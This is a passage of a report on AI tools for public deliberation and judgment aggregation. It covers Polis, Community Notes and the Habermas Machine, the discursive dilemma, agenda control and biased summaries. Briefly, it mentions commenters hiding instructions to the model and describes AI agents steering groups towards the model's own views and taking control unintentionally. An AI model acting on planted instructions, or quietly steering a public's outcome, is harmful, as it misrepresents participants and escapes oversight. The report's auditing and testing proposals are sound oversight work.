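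Community Notes comes closest to forming a group agent. Its formula keeps working when any contributor leaves, and winning notes appear without anyone's permission. But the formula responds only to ratings, so Community Notes resembles Pettit's sunflower, which copes with only one kind of variation. When a Telegram channel asked its subscribers to vote down a note, the contributors had no procedure for deciding how to respond. Only X could change the formula, so the company, rather than the contributors, has the flexibility that Pettit requires.

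### The road repair in four procedures

The town's road repair shows how four of these procedures treat linked questions. Of 100 residents, 40 think all three conditions for the work hold, and three blocs of 20 each reject a different condition. Suppose everyone judges five statements: one for each condition, one that all three hold, and one that at least one fails. Suppose also that Polis and Community Notes both separate the 40 from the 60, and that residents rate a note helpful if they agree with it. The Habermas Machine works with small groups, so its group has two residents who accept all three conditions and one from each bloc. These five consider each proposition separately, choosing between a statement for it and one against.

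| Procedure | Each condition | "All three hold" | "At least one fails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polis (consensus score) | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Community Notes (0.40 needed to appear) | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Habermas Machine | Wins 4 to 1 | Loses 2 to 3 | Wins 3 to 2 |
| Slate of five statements | Four accept it | Two say so | Three imply it |

The Habermas Machine reproduces the discursive dilemma exactly, because the Schulze method is a majority vote when there are two options. If the only question were whether to start work, the system could put all these considerations into one text, and a good model would probably avoid contradicting itself there. But the system has no step that compares the winning statements on different questions.

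The slate contradicts itself too, but it does so legitimately, since each statement represents a different fifth of the town.

Polis and Community Notes seem to do better. They accept the three conditions and take no position on whether all three hold, which is consistent but doesn't help the road crew. They are consistent by luck, because all the dissenters are on one side and so neither of the last two statements has support from both sides.

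Suppose there are ten conditions and a different tenth of the town rejects each one. Every condition has 90% support, but everybody thinks at least one fails. If the software puts five of the ten blocs on each side, Polis gives each condition 0.77 and the claim that at least one fails 0.96. Community Notes gives them 0.65 and 0.75, so it would display all eleven notes, which can't all be true. All eleven would also pass the 80% threshold that vTaiwan used for Uber. This can happen because bridging selects statements that both sides accept, and both sides can accept every statement in a contradictory set.

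A more expressive way of recording opinions doesn't solve the problem. According to *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (2017), the same difficulty arises in any logic that adds to ordinary propositional logic without changing it.

Asking for numerical estimates does not help either. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine three experts estimating a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures multiply correctly, but the medians do not. The median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Averages have the same problem. Dietrich and List point out that it also arises when combining the inputs of several AI agents.

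### Tests of language models

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether a language model that combines many people's views on linked propositions returns consistent positions. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) describes the closest experiment, an easier task in which models simulate the opinions of several social groups on a scale and then give an "average" or "neutral" opinion. If the average lies outside the range of the groups' opinions, the result is statistically impossible. This test covers one question at a time, so a model could pass the test on every question about the roads and still give answers that contradict each other.

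Contradictions could arise if a model uses different rules in different sessions. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) asked models to choose for a group without telling them which rule to use, then compared their choices with two reference rules. In one experiment, GPT's choices fitted one of the rules 95.5% of the time, Qwen's 59.2% and Claude's 43.9%. Choices also varied within each model. If a model infers the decision to repair from the three conditions in one session and counts residents' overall views in another, it will tell the road crew to start and tell the newspaper that most residents think something stands in the way.

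Lists of rules for chatbots have a similar gap. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats a constitution as a case of judgment aggregation, in which someone has to decide which principles conflict and how to break ties. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that Collective Constitutional AI offers no formal guarantees and doesn't draw on results from social choice theory.

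*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) suggests a way to measure the gap. It keeps the principles fixed and compares the results of a language model applying the whole list with those of explicit rules, such as a majority vote among the principles. Where the results differ, the written list doesn't settle the answer, which depends on the model or rule used to apply it.

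A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could write comments for a few hundred invented towns, some with a discursive dilemma and some without, and ask a model for each town's position on each proposition in a separate session. They could count the contradictions, then repeat the test with the model's earlier answers in its prompt. Invented opinions would be enough because the test measures consistency, not whether the model understands real people.

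### What would have to be added

A public that wanted to become an agent would need at least four things that these cases mostly lack.

The simplest missing feature is a standing record of the group's positions and the votes behind them. Habermolt stores each user's views in her delegate's memory but keeps no such record for the group. Without it, a town can't know that a decision in September conflicts with one it made in June.

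It would also need to check for contradictions. Any three of the town's four majority results are consistent, so a system that only compared each new position with each old one would never find the conflict among all four. A record of 1,000 positions contains about 41 billion sets of four to check. Logic software has much faster methods, but someone must first translate the positions into exact propositions, and a model could easily misread "fix them before winter, if there's money".

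Software could also resolve the conflict without asking anyone. Dietrich and List describe distance-based rules, which pick the consistent set of judgments that is closest overall to the members' own. Suppose members answer four questions, one on each of the three conditions and one on whether all of them hold, and distance is the number of answers that differ. Accepting everything is two answers away from each of the 60 dissenters, a total of 120. The next closest set is any one bloc's own answers, with a total of 160. So the town repairs its roads, even though 60 residents judged that not all three conditions hold.

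For their position to be their own, residents need the system to return conflicts to them, and they need a way to settle those conflicts. The statements of partial agreement that Tessler and colleagues suggest could lead into a vote or a negotiation. For the town, the system would list the four results and ask residents which one to give up.

A simple vote on that question might not settle much. If each resident votes to drop the result she disagrees with, "at least one fails" gets 40 votes and each condition gets 20, so "at least one fails" is dropped and the repair goes ahead. But in a run-off between "at least one fails" and any one condition, the 60 who oppose the repair would presumably vote to keep "at least one fails". Residents would need to talk, and to see how the system had counted their comments. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* finds a similar demand throughout the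 criticisms of the Habermas Machine, that participants be able to trace and contest how it represents them.

Finally, some institution has to be bound to act. The nearest example is vTaiwan's rule that the government must adopt a consensus or explain why not, but the rule applied only once to each consultation. A lasting commitment would require a later council that wanted to abandon the repair to reopen the recorded position and reverse it publicly.

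### Member, secretary or controller

An AI system that did this work could be a secretary, a member or a controller. A secretary would keep the minutes and tell the meeting when a motion clashed with an earlier one. A member would have views of its own that counted towards the result. A controller would decide which majority to overrule. If the system applied a distance-based rule that nobody had voted for, it would be a controller, even if everyone called it a secretary.

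Some evidence suggests that AI systems can gain control without anyone intending it. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) gave AI agents different evidence and starting positions, had them discuss an issue, and compared the majority's conclusion with the underlying model's direct answer. The two generally matched 65–76% of the time. Chance and good reasons explain some of these matches, but the paper concludes that discussion often pulls the agents towards positions the model already favours.

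*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compared groups of agents with 100 human groups that had worked on the Wason task, a logic puzzle about testing a rule. Each agent started from one participant's answer before the discussion. In a follow-up analysis based on submitted answers, the agent groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 percentage points for a chat model and 44 for a reasoning mode. About a fifth of the people never posted, while agents almost always did. The gap was nearly the same in a comparison that matched participation. Agreement among AI delegates is therefore poor evidence that their users would have agreed.

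In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, the philosopher David Storrs-Fox thinks that groups with both human and AI members can be agents, but that an agent is to blame for an action only if it could bring moral understanding to bear on it. Current AI systems plausibly lack that understanding, so the group has to get it from its human members, who must play an appropriate part in the action. If the town's system detected a conflict, resolved it and sent out the crew by itself, the town might not be to blame for what followed, even though it had residents who understood perfectly well what was wrong. Returning conflicts to residents would help the town meet this condition for blame, as well as making the position theirs.

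He also denies that one can always hold the human members responsible as a separate group. The left-handed employees of a company don't form an agent, since nothing coordinates them apart from the company. By the same reasoning, if an AI system were the only thing organizing a public, the residents alone wouldn't form an agent either. The agent would be the residents and the system together, so whoever could switch off the system could end the agent.

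### Publics built through conflict

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han object that the picture of democracy behind much of this work treats a public as a snapshot of opinions, which better technology could make more accurate. In their view, publics are lasting organizations that people build around shared problems. Members become loyal to one another, fight over what to do, and compromise because they expect to meet again. Their interests also change in the process, so a system that collects opinions at the start would miss what matters most.

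One example is a public that formed around an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but then had to share it with patients and donor families. It took a decade to reach a compromise that most of those involved could accept.

Their other example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota whose members include 46 Muslim centres and community organizations, 500 child-care centres, churches and a rural organizing project. When the US Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while the Muslim coalition and some rural members supported the ruling. The leaders had met regularly for years to negotiate their differences, and decided to stay together. The next year ISAIAH was part of a wider alliance that won a large package of social legislation,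 though its side had only a one-seat majority in the state senate.

In 2022, an AI mediator would presumably have told ISAIAH's members only what they already knew, that they disagreed about abortion. They needed a reason to stay in a group that had just disappointed them, and nothing in the seven cases would have given them one.

This objection is strong against building a public out of software alone, but weaker against group agency. Pettit also requires standing procedures that outlast any one plan, and ISAIAH is a good example of a group that revises its commitments when it meets a conflict. His account doesn't strictly require loyalty, since a worker who would otherwise starve can be a member of a company. But a consultation pays no wages, so it probably needs loyalty more than a company does.

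Farrell and Han also admit that most political groups of this kind don't work like ISAIAH, and that strong civic associations helped the Nazis gain power in Germany. They allow that the Habermas Machine might help an organization with interests of its own to find common purposes. It would then be assisting an existing group agent, which is easier than creating one.

### If group agents are fictions

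In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) accepts the discursive dilemma but denies that it gives groups minds of their own. He holds that we should attribute no more mentality to a system than we need to explain its behaviour. Individuals choose which questions a group votes on, and they can misreport their views to get the result they want. Moen argues that once we account for this, the individuals' preferences explain the result, and talk of group agents is at most a useful fiction.

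The town can illustrate strategic voting. It votes on the three conditions and infers the rest, a procedure that should send the crew out. But if the 60 opponents of the repair all vote that there is no money, funding gets only 40 votes and the repair stops, even though 40 of those opponents believe the money is there. The town then holds a belief that 80% of its residents think is false, only because the opponents want to stop the repair. In Moen's own example, a group rejects a proposition that every member believes.

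Realists reply that explanations of this kind are not always enough. List thinks that explanations of firms and states fail without models of agency, and he compares accepting group agency on this ground with believing in gravity because physics needs it. He allows that a group can be an agent even if its members struggle over its direction, as long as its overall behaviour still makes sense only as an agent's. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) restates the realist case, arguing that a suitably organized collective can meet the functional conditions for having beliefs and desires on "social as opposed to electronic hardware".

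Moen answers that individuals, unlike the neurons in a brain, have strategies. That is true, and it shows that a group's members influence its positions, which realists accept. But it doesn't show that we could use the preferences of a company's current staff to predict what the company will do in ten years, after most of them have left.

Who is right matters little for a public, because Moen grants that a group can behave predictably enough to make commitments and function in society, which is what the proposal needs. His point about false reports matters more, because it applies whether the group agent is real or fictional. People who write to an AI system in private can't easily see how others are voting, which makes strategic misreporting harder, but an organized campaign can still tell its supporters what to write.

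### A standards board that breaks the axioms

Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, question whether List and Pettit's theorem is at all informative about real groups. They tested its requirements against the International Accounting Standards Board, whose rules apply in more than 100 countries, using 21 interviews conducted between 2009 and 2016.

| Requirement | What happened at the board |
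|---|---|
| Accept any combination of opinions | Two people hand-picked the first 14 members, who were largely like-minded |
| Consistent and complete positions | Published standards used conflicting definitions of a "liability" |
| Treat members equally | A forceful subgroup dominated, and some members secretly shaped or wrote the drafts they voted on |
| Judge each proposition separately, in the same way | The board's predecessor adopted an American standard almost word for word, because it needed one in time to survive |

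In each case, facts about individuals explain what the group did. Alexander and Morley conclude that the requirements don't describe most groups, and that only consistency makes sense as a general ideal. They allow that irreducible group agents might exist, but think that those who believe in them now have to provide an example.

Alexander and Morley's criticism has less force against using the theorem as a design test. Nobody can choose the members of a public for their like-mindedness, so a system that serves a public should handle any combination of opinions. Alexander and Morley also accept that equal treatment is defensible where democratic legitimacy matters. The requirement to give up is judging each proposition separately, as List and Pettit also think. A designer then has to choose which majority to override.

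The accounting board also shows how much consistency an agent needs. It had a written framework of concepts to keep its standards compatible, and it withdrew a proposed standard when critics pointed out that its definition of a liability differed from the framework's. But it left in force another standard with a definition very similar to the one it withdrew. Companies across the world still had to follow the board's rules, and everyone treated them as the board's own. So a public could tolerate some contradictions and still count as an agent, if somebody looks for them and has the authority to make changes. Alexander and Morley add that a group is sometimes wise to put off a decision. This is a fair defence of the silence that Polis and Community Notes would produce about the roads, but only if the town knows that the question is still open.

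## Who sets the agenda: the power of the designers

Whoever runs the town's system decides which question residents answer first, and that choice can determine whether the roads get repaired. Political scientists have studied this kind of agenda control in committees since the 1970s, and much of what they found applies to AI tools.

### How the order of votes picks the winner

Suppose three voters have to choose one of three options.

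| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The chair puts two of the options to a vote, then holds a second vote between the winner and the third.

| The chair wants | First vote | Second vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C | A beats B |
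| B | C beats A | B beats C |
| C | A beats B | C beats A |

If everyone votes for the option they prefer in each round, the option that enters last wins, so the chair only has to hold back her favourite. Voter 2 can stop the chair from getting A, but only by voting for C in the first round even though she prefers B. C then beats A, and Voter 2 gets her second choice instead of her third. To see that this would work, she has to know the order of the votes and how the others will vote.

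McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when options differ in more than one respect, as budgets do, majority cycles can generally be expected to include nearly every option. A chain of proposals then connects almost any two options, and a majority prefers each proposal in the chain to the one before.

For example, three councillors are setting a budget for roads and parks, in millions of pounds. Ann wants 20 for each, Ben wants 30 for roads and 20 for parks, and Cat wants 20 for roads and 30 for parks. Each prefers whichever budget is closer to their own, measured in a straight line on a graph. The current budget is 23 for each.

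| Vote | New proposal (roads, parks) | Who prefers it to the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26, 26 | Ben and Cat |
| 2 | 26, 15 | Ann and Ben |
| 3 | 34, 23 | Ben and Cat |
| 4 | 7, 23 | Ann and Cat |
| 5 | 26, 42 | Ben and Cat |

Every proposal passes by two to one, but all three councillors like the final budget less than the one they started with. Ann's distance from her ideal grows from 4.2 to 22.8.

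Real chairs rarely manage anything like this. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) sets out what it requires. The chair must know everybody's preferences, and the voters must act on tiny differences, as Cat does in the third vote when she gives up a budget 16.2 away from her ideal for one 15.7 away. The voters must also either not foresee the later proposals or vote honestly anyway. Finally, the current budget must enter the voting at the start. British and American parliamentary procedure normally brings it in last, and here it would then beat the final proposal by three votes to none.

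Feld and colleagues also show that moving a group away from the centre of its members' opinions takes a long agenda or wild swings, like the drop from 34 to 7 for roads. They measure this difficulty using lines that have no more than half the voters on either side. If all these lines cross at one point, that point beats every other option. Usually they don't, and the smallest circle that touches them all, called the yolk, measures how far the group is from having such a point. The smaller the yolk, the less a chair can do. A chair is therefore more likely to choose among several moderate outcomes than to produce an absurd one.

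AI tools weaken some of these limits. An operator can estimate everybody's preferences with a model that predicts how each person would rank any statement, and can generate new options with almost no effort. The Habermas Machine's final ballot also offers two statements that the system wrote, so neither has to beat an existing position. Adding "neither of these" to that ballot would restore some of the protection of parliamentary procedure.

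### Evidence from committees

The economist Charles Plott and his colleague Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that was going to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. A few hundred fleets were still possible, members disagreed strongly, and the two had a chance to shape the agenda. This led them to research how agendas affect group decisions. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) conclude that, within a range of circumstances, a person can apparently control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They did not yet know how wide that range was.

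*Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) follows up on experiments in which committees eliminated options in a sequence of votes. In those experiments, the agenda clearly mattered when members could hardly talk to one another. But members who can talk may work out what the chair is doing and agree on a response.

Participants in Polis cannot reply to one another, and members of a Habermas Machine group never meet. Neither tool eliminates options one vote at a time, so the experimental results don't apply to them directly. The Schulze method compares all the options at once, so designers can't influence the result by choosing the order of the votes. They can still decide which options are on the list, and participants who can't talk to one another will find it hard to notice what is missing.

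### The order of linked questions

The order in which a group considers linked yes-or-no questions can also change its answers. List (2004), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, calls this path-dependence. He assumes that earlier decisions constrain later ones, and proves that path-dependence occurs exactly when the decision-maker, whether a person or a group, violates certain requirements of rationality.

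Each resident in the road example has consistent views, so the order of the questions wouldn't change her own conclusion. But the town's majorities are inconsistent, so the order determines the outcome. Of the 24 possible orders for the four questions, the six that end with "do all three conditions hold?" lead to the repair, and the other 18 stop it. An organizer who wants the repair can get it by choosing one of those six, while one who picks an order at random has a three in four chance of stopping it without intending to.

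List notes that path-dependence also makes decisions vulnerable to strategic voting. Under any of the six orders that lead to the repair, its 60 opponents would be tempted to vote together against a condition that most of them accept, such as the funding, if they could see the whole agenda.

### Ten points of control

The designers of an AI platform can shape the agenda in many ways besides ordering the questions. The table gives one example of each from the cases described earlier.

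| Point of control | Example | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Only people who followed news about AI could help to write the public constitution | Researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project |
| Question | Meta's 2023 forum asked how chatbots should behave, not who should enforce the answers | Meta chose the subject |
| Seed statements | At least nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the public constitution | The same researchers as for recruitment |
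| Moderation | About half the comments on Uber never reached the final analysis | vTaiwan's moderators |
| Model and prompt | Instructions told a model which political views to avoid when playing simulated citizens | The researchers who built the simulated assembly |
| Training objective | Google DeepMind tuned the Habermas Machine to write statements that people endorse | Google DeepMind |
| Aggregation rule | A note on X needs support from both sides of one inferred divide | X |
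| Threshold | The cut-off for the public constitution excluded rules that 80% of both groups supported | The same researchers as for recruitment |
| Summary | Meta reported a consensus on chatbot memory without users' right to delete their history | Meta |
| Uptake | Internal reviewers accepted, deferred or rejected changes to the Model Spec | OpenAI |

The right-hand column lists no participants. They had some power in these cases, since they wrote nearly all the statements about Uber and chose the subject in the Recursive Public project. But in most rows, the people who decided worked for the organization that paid for the exercise or built the tool.

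It also matters how many stages one party controls. In vTaiwan, volunteers set the 80% threshold but could not make law, while the ministries that could did not run the vote. Anthropic and its partner controlled every stage of the public constitution except the votes. A party that controls several stages can change the result with only a small effect at each. Suppose 48% of a town supports a proposal, and recruitment, moderation and the model's predictions each make a supporter's view 10% more likely than an opponent's to get through. The system would report 55% support, although no single stage looks badly skewed.

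Recruitment happens twice if the tool includes a trained model. The Habermas Machine learned to predict preferences from the rankings of a convenience sample of 2,110 people from the UK. Tessler and colleagues report that this sample had too few people over 65, but that the system worked equally well with a representative sample. Good average performance can still hide worse predictions for a single group, and they call for tests on particular groups.

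The wording of a question can also slant it. Palomo Hernández cites a DeepMind example question that asks whether it would be a good idea to "further increase" corporation tax, where "further" may suggest that taxes have already gone up a lot. He also objects that searching for potentially divisive questions leaves out matters on which people already agree but might want to reconsider. He takes his standard from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that members of a democratic association must have the exclusive opportunity to decide what goes on its agenda.

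### Whose views the summaries leave out

A model can affect the result even if nobody running it wants any particular outcome. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes the largest test of this covered in this report, which uses a dataset called DeliberationBank. For each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, 300 Americans wrote their opinions. Five language models summarized samples of these 3,000 opinions, producing 750 summaries. Then 4,500 other people each wrote an opinion on one question and rated a summary on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for making policy.

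The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it as a judge to score summaries from 18 language models. To study people with minority views, they collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI has changed people's lives, and asked each writer whether her view differed from most Americans'. Every model's summaries represented those who said yes less well than the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models were 0.07 apart in overall score.

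The researchers also used software to pick out the most unusual opinions in each camp or topic. Most models represented these less well too, by an average of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. Randomly chosen sets of the same size showed a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so small group size doesn't explain the effect.

There was little overlap between the people who gave unusual answers and those who thought their views were uncommon. One person who used AI to help brew kombucha gave an unusual answer but didn't think he was in a minority. Another wrote, as many others had, that more data was needed to judge the tariffs, but she thought her view was uncommon.

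Even a fair summary should produce some of the gap, because a page covering 1,000 opinions can't give the kombucha brewer much space. The result for people who hold common views but feel alone in them is more troubling. The researchers suggest that summaries overlook these people because they write with less confidence or clarity. If so, such a tool gives more weight to people who sound sure of themselves.

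The judge model is the weak point in this evidence. Its scores correlated moderately with people's ratings (about 0.48), and when it ranked the five original models, it agreed with people least about representation. The same gap would appear if the judge scored hesitant opinions low whatever the summary said. Asking the 1,000 writers to rate the summaries would be a better test. The original raters also saw only summaries written by models, so the study can't show whether a human clerk would have been fairer.

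General-purpose models were much worse judges. Their ratings did not correlate with people's above 0.4 on any measure, so an organizer who asks a chatbot whether a summary is fair learns little from the answer. The summaries also stopped improving once a model had about 100 opinions, which is a serious limit for a tool meant to serve a whole public.

Lazar and Manuali describe other evidence for this. When researchers had language models summarize public comments submitted to a US government agency, the models often made subtle but significant changes to their meaning. Other work suggests that models report the most frequent points fairly well but do worse with rare but important ones. In the town, a summary might report that 300 residents complained about potholes but miss the one who pointed out that the works would block the only ramp to the clinic.

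### Steering and bias

A slanted result can come from someone who wants it, a flaw nobody has noticed, or an outsider who attacks the system. These causes need different remedies, even though their results can look identical.

A mirror test can detect a slant in an AI system's summaries without identifying its cause. A tester takes 100 comments, 70 for a proposal and 30 against, and rewrites each one to take the opposite side with reasons of equal quality. A neutral system should produce mirrored summaries of the two sets. If it describes the original comments as showing strong support but the reversed ones as showing mixed feelings, it favours the proposal.

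To find out whether anybody intended the slant, investigators need records of who changed the prompt or the threshold, when, and whether that person had already seen the results. Organizers can make deliberate steering much harder by fixing and publishing these settings before collecting any opinions. This does nothing about unintended bias, which calls for tests like the mirror test and changes to the model. It also does little about outside attacks. Lazar and Manuali point out that in a high-stakes decision, people would have an obvious incentive to hide instructions to the model in their comments.

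Bias can also become steering over time. A company may not know at first that its summaries favour confident writers. If a tester tells the company and it leaves the system unchanged, the effect is then at least partly the company's choice.

### The charge of depoliticization

Some critics think that better-designed tools would not solve the main problem. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that organizers of citizens' assemblies tend to see the assemblies' problems as technical ones, such as cost, speed, translation and scale, which technology can fix. In this view, the technical focus draws attention away from whether small panels of citizens are a good way to practise democracy. It also sidelines parties, trade unions and social movements, through which people without money or office can put pressure on those who have them.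 And it leaves unquestioned the ownership of most of the technology by a small group of large companies.

Their main example is a European Union citizens' panel on virtual worlds, which they observed in 2023. The organizers gave participants headsets to meet as avatars in a virtual European Commission, but nearly all the online session took place on an ordinary video call. The headsets added nothing to the discussion and made it harder for older people to take part. The final recommendations were very friendly to business and called for close cooperation with the private sector.

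One panel can't show that the technology or the format caused those recommendations, since the participants may have wanted them anyway. Sponsored deliberation also doesn't always favor companies. In Meta's forum on AI glasses, most American participants rejected the idea that companies should decide how people use the glasses. The point about ownership is harder to answer, because the participants gave their views to a company that had no duty to act on them.

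Defenders of AI tools can reply that people have always held this kind of power, often less visibly. Pollsters choose the wording of their questions, and party leaders influence which motions reach a conference. Oleart and Palomo Hernández themselves describe how, in the European panels, facilitators summarize and categorize what people say, and the organizing team pools the groups' proposals and puts together the final set for the vote. They also accept that the biases of facilitators and translators can affect the outcome. Anyone can recount the published UberX votes under another rule, but there is no way to rerun a discussion with a different facilitator.

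The comparison favours AI tools only where outsiders can inspect them. Lazar and Manuali argue that we should expect more from a computer system than from human summarizers, because people can be held accountable and their errors tend to cancel out. To illustrate the second reason, suppose 100 towns each hold a consultation, and each facilitator has a random slant, typically about 10 points in either direction. The average slant across all the towns would typically be about one point. A single model with the same three-point slant in every town would be fairer than most of the facilitators in their own towns, but its average slant nationally would be about three times theirs. The facilitators' national advantage shrinks if they share a slant, for instance because the same few consultancies trained them.

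### Open code, open questions and second opinions

Publishing the code and data works best for the counting stages. Outsiders used X's published ratings to find faults in the formula for Community Notes, and the votes on Anthropic's public constitution let anyone try another cut-off. Publication helps much less when a language model writes the text. Lazar and Manuali point out that no explicit rule leads from the opinions to the statement, and that a different random seed would probably give quite different results. Organizers could run the model 50 times on the same opinions and publish all the versions, which would at least show how much the statement depends on chance. Publishing comments may also expose the people who wrote them, and openness doesn't change who took part or what the organizers asked.

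Letting participants propose the questions addresses Dahl's standard directly. Taiwan's Join platform already does this through petitions. But when people send in 500 proposals, somebody has to decide which ones go forward, and organized groups will send in more than their share. Open proposals also don't remove agenda control from a majority cycle, because the last option to enter wins and each camp therefore has a reason to wait. A deadline for proposals, followed by a rule that compares all of them at once, would remove that reason. A town could also reserve a few places on the agenda for questions that reach a fixed number of signatures, which would limit how much the organizers can keep out.

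Running several independent systems on the same opinions can expose a fault in one of them, but it can miss a fault they share. In DeliberationBank, all 18 models did worse at representing people who felt they were in a minority, so an organizer who compared the models' summaries and found them alike would have missed the problem. Using several systems can also create a new point of control, because if they return different statements, whoever picks one decides the result. Organizers could avoid this by promising in advance to publish every statement and to treat any serious disagreement as a sign that the public has no settled position.

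Outside auditors can test what participants can't see. They could add 30 invented comments about the clinic's ramp to a collection of 1,000 and check whether the summary mentions the ramp. They could also repeat the mirror test whenever the supplier changes the model. Tessler and colleagues likewise think that AI in democratic processes will need continuous monitoring and a way for people to intervene. The quality of an audit depends on the auditors' access and independence, and a sponsor that pays for one may prefer that it examine the code but not the questions.

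Auditors can report that a cut-off of 0.60 would have let in rules that 80% of both groups supported, but they can't say whether the public constitution should have included those rules.

### Voting on the procedure

If no expert can say which rule is right, the public could choose one. Palomo Hernández holds that in a deliberative democracy every topic should remain open to challenge, including the procedures.

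The timing of a vote on procedure matters. Suppose the town has to choose between voting on each of the three conditions separately and voting once on whether all of them hold. If residents already know one another's views on the roads, the 60 who think a condition fails will choose the single vote and the 40 who want the repair will choose separate votes, so the vote on procedure only repeats the vote on the roads. If residents instead choose a procedure in January for every decision of the coming year, few of them can tell whom it will favour, so they have more reason to choose one they think is fair.

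Somebody also has to decide who may take part in the vote, which procedures are on the ballot, and how to count the votes. If the town votes on those matters, the same questions arise about that vote, and so on without end. With three procedures on the ballot, majorities could even prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Whoever set the order of the head-to-head votes could then pick the winner.

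Looking for a rule that would survive a vote held under that same rule doesn't always stop this regress, because competing rules can both survive. Suppose 60% of a town's residents want to decide things by simple majority and 40% want to require two-thirds. If the town currently uses simple majority, that rule wins 60 to 40 and stays. If it currently requires two-thirds for any change, 60% isn't enough to replace that rule. The result depends on which rule the town started with.

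Every democracy has this problem, and none has solved it by argument. People accept a starting rule because it is familiar, they understand it, and they can change it later. A new AI system has none of these advantages, so its authority has to come from something that has them, such as an ordinary referendum or an elected council. That vote should include the option of not using the system. The example of the two rules also suggests that the starting point should favour the residents over the supplier. For instance, permission to use the system could lapse after two years unless its supporters won another vote.
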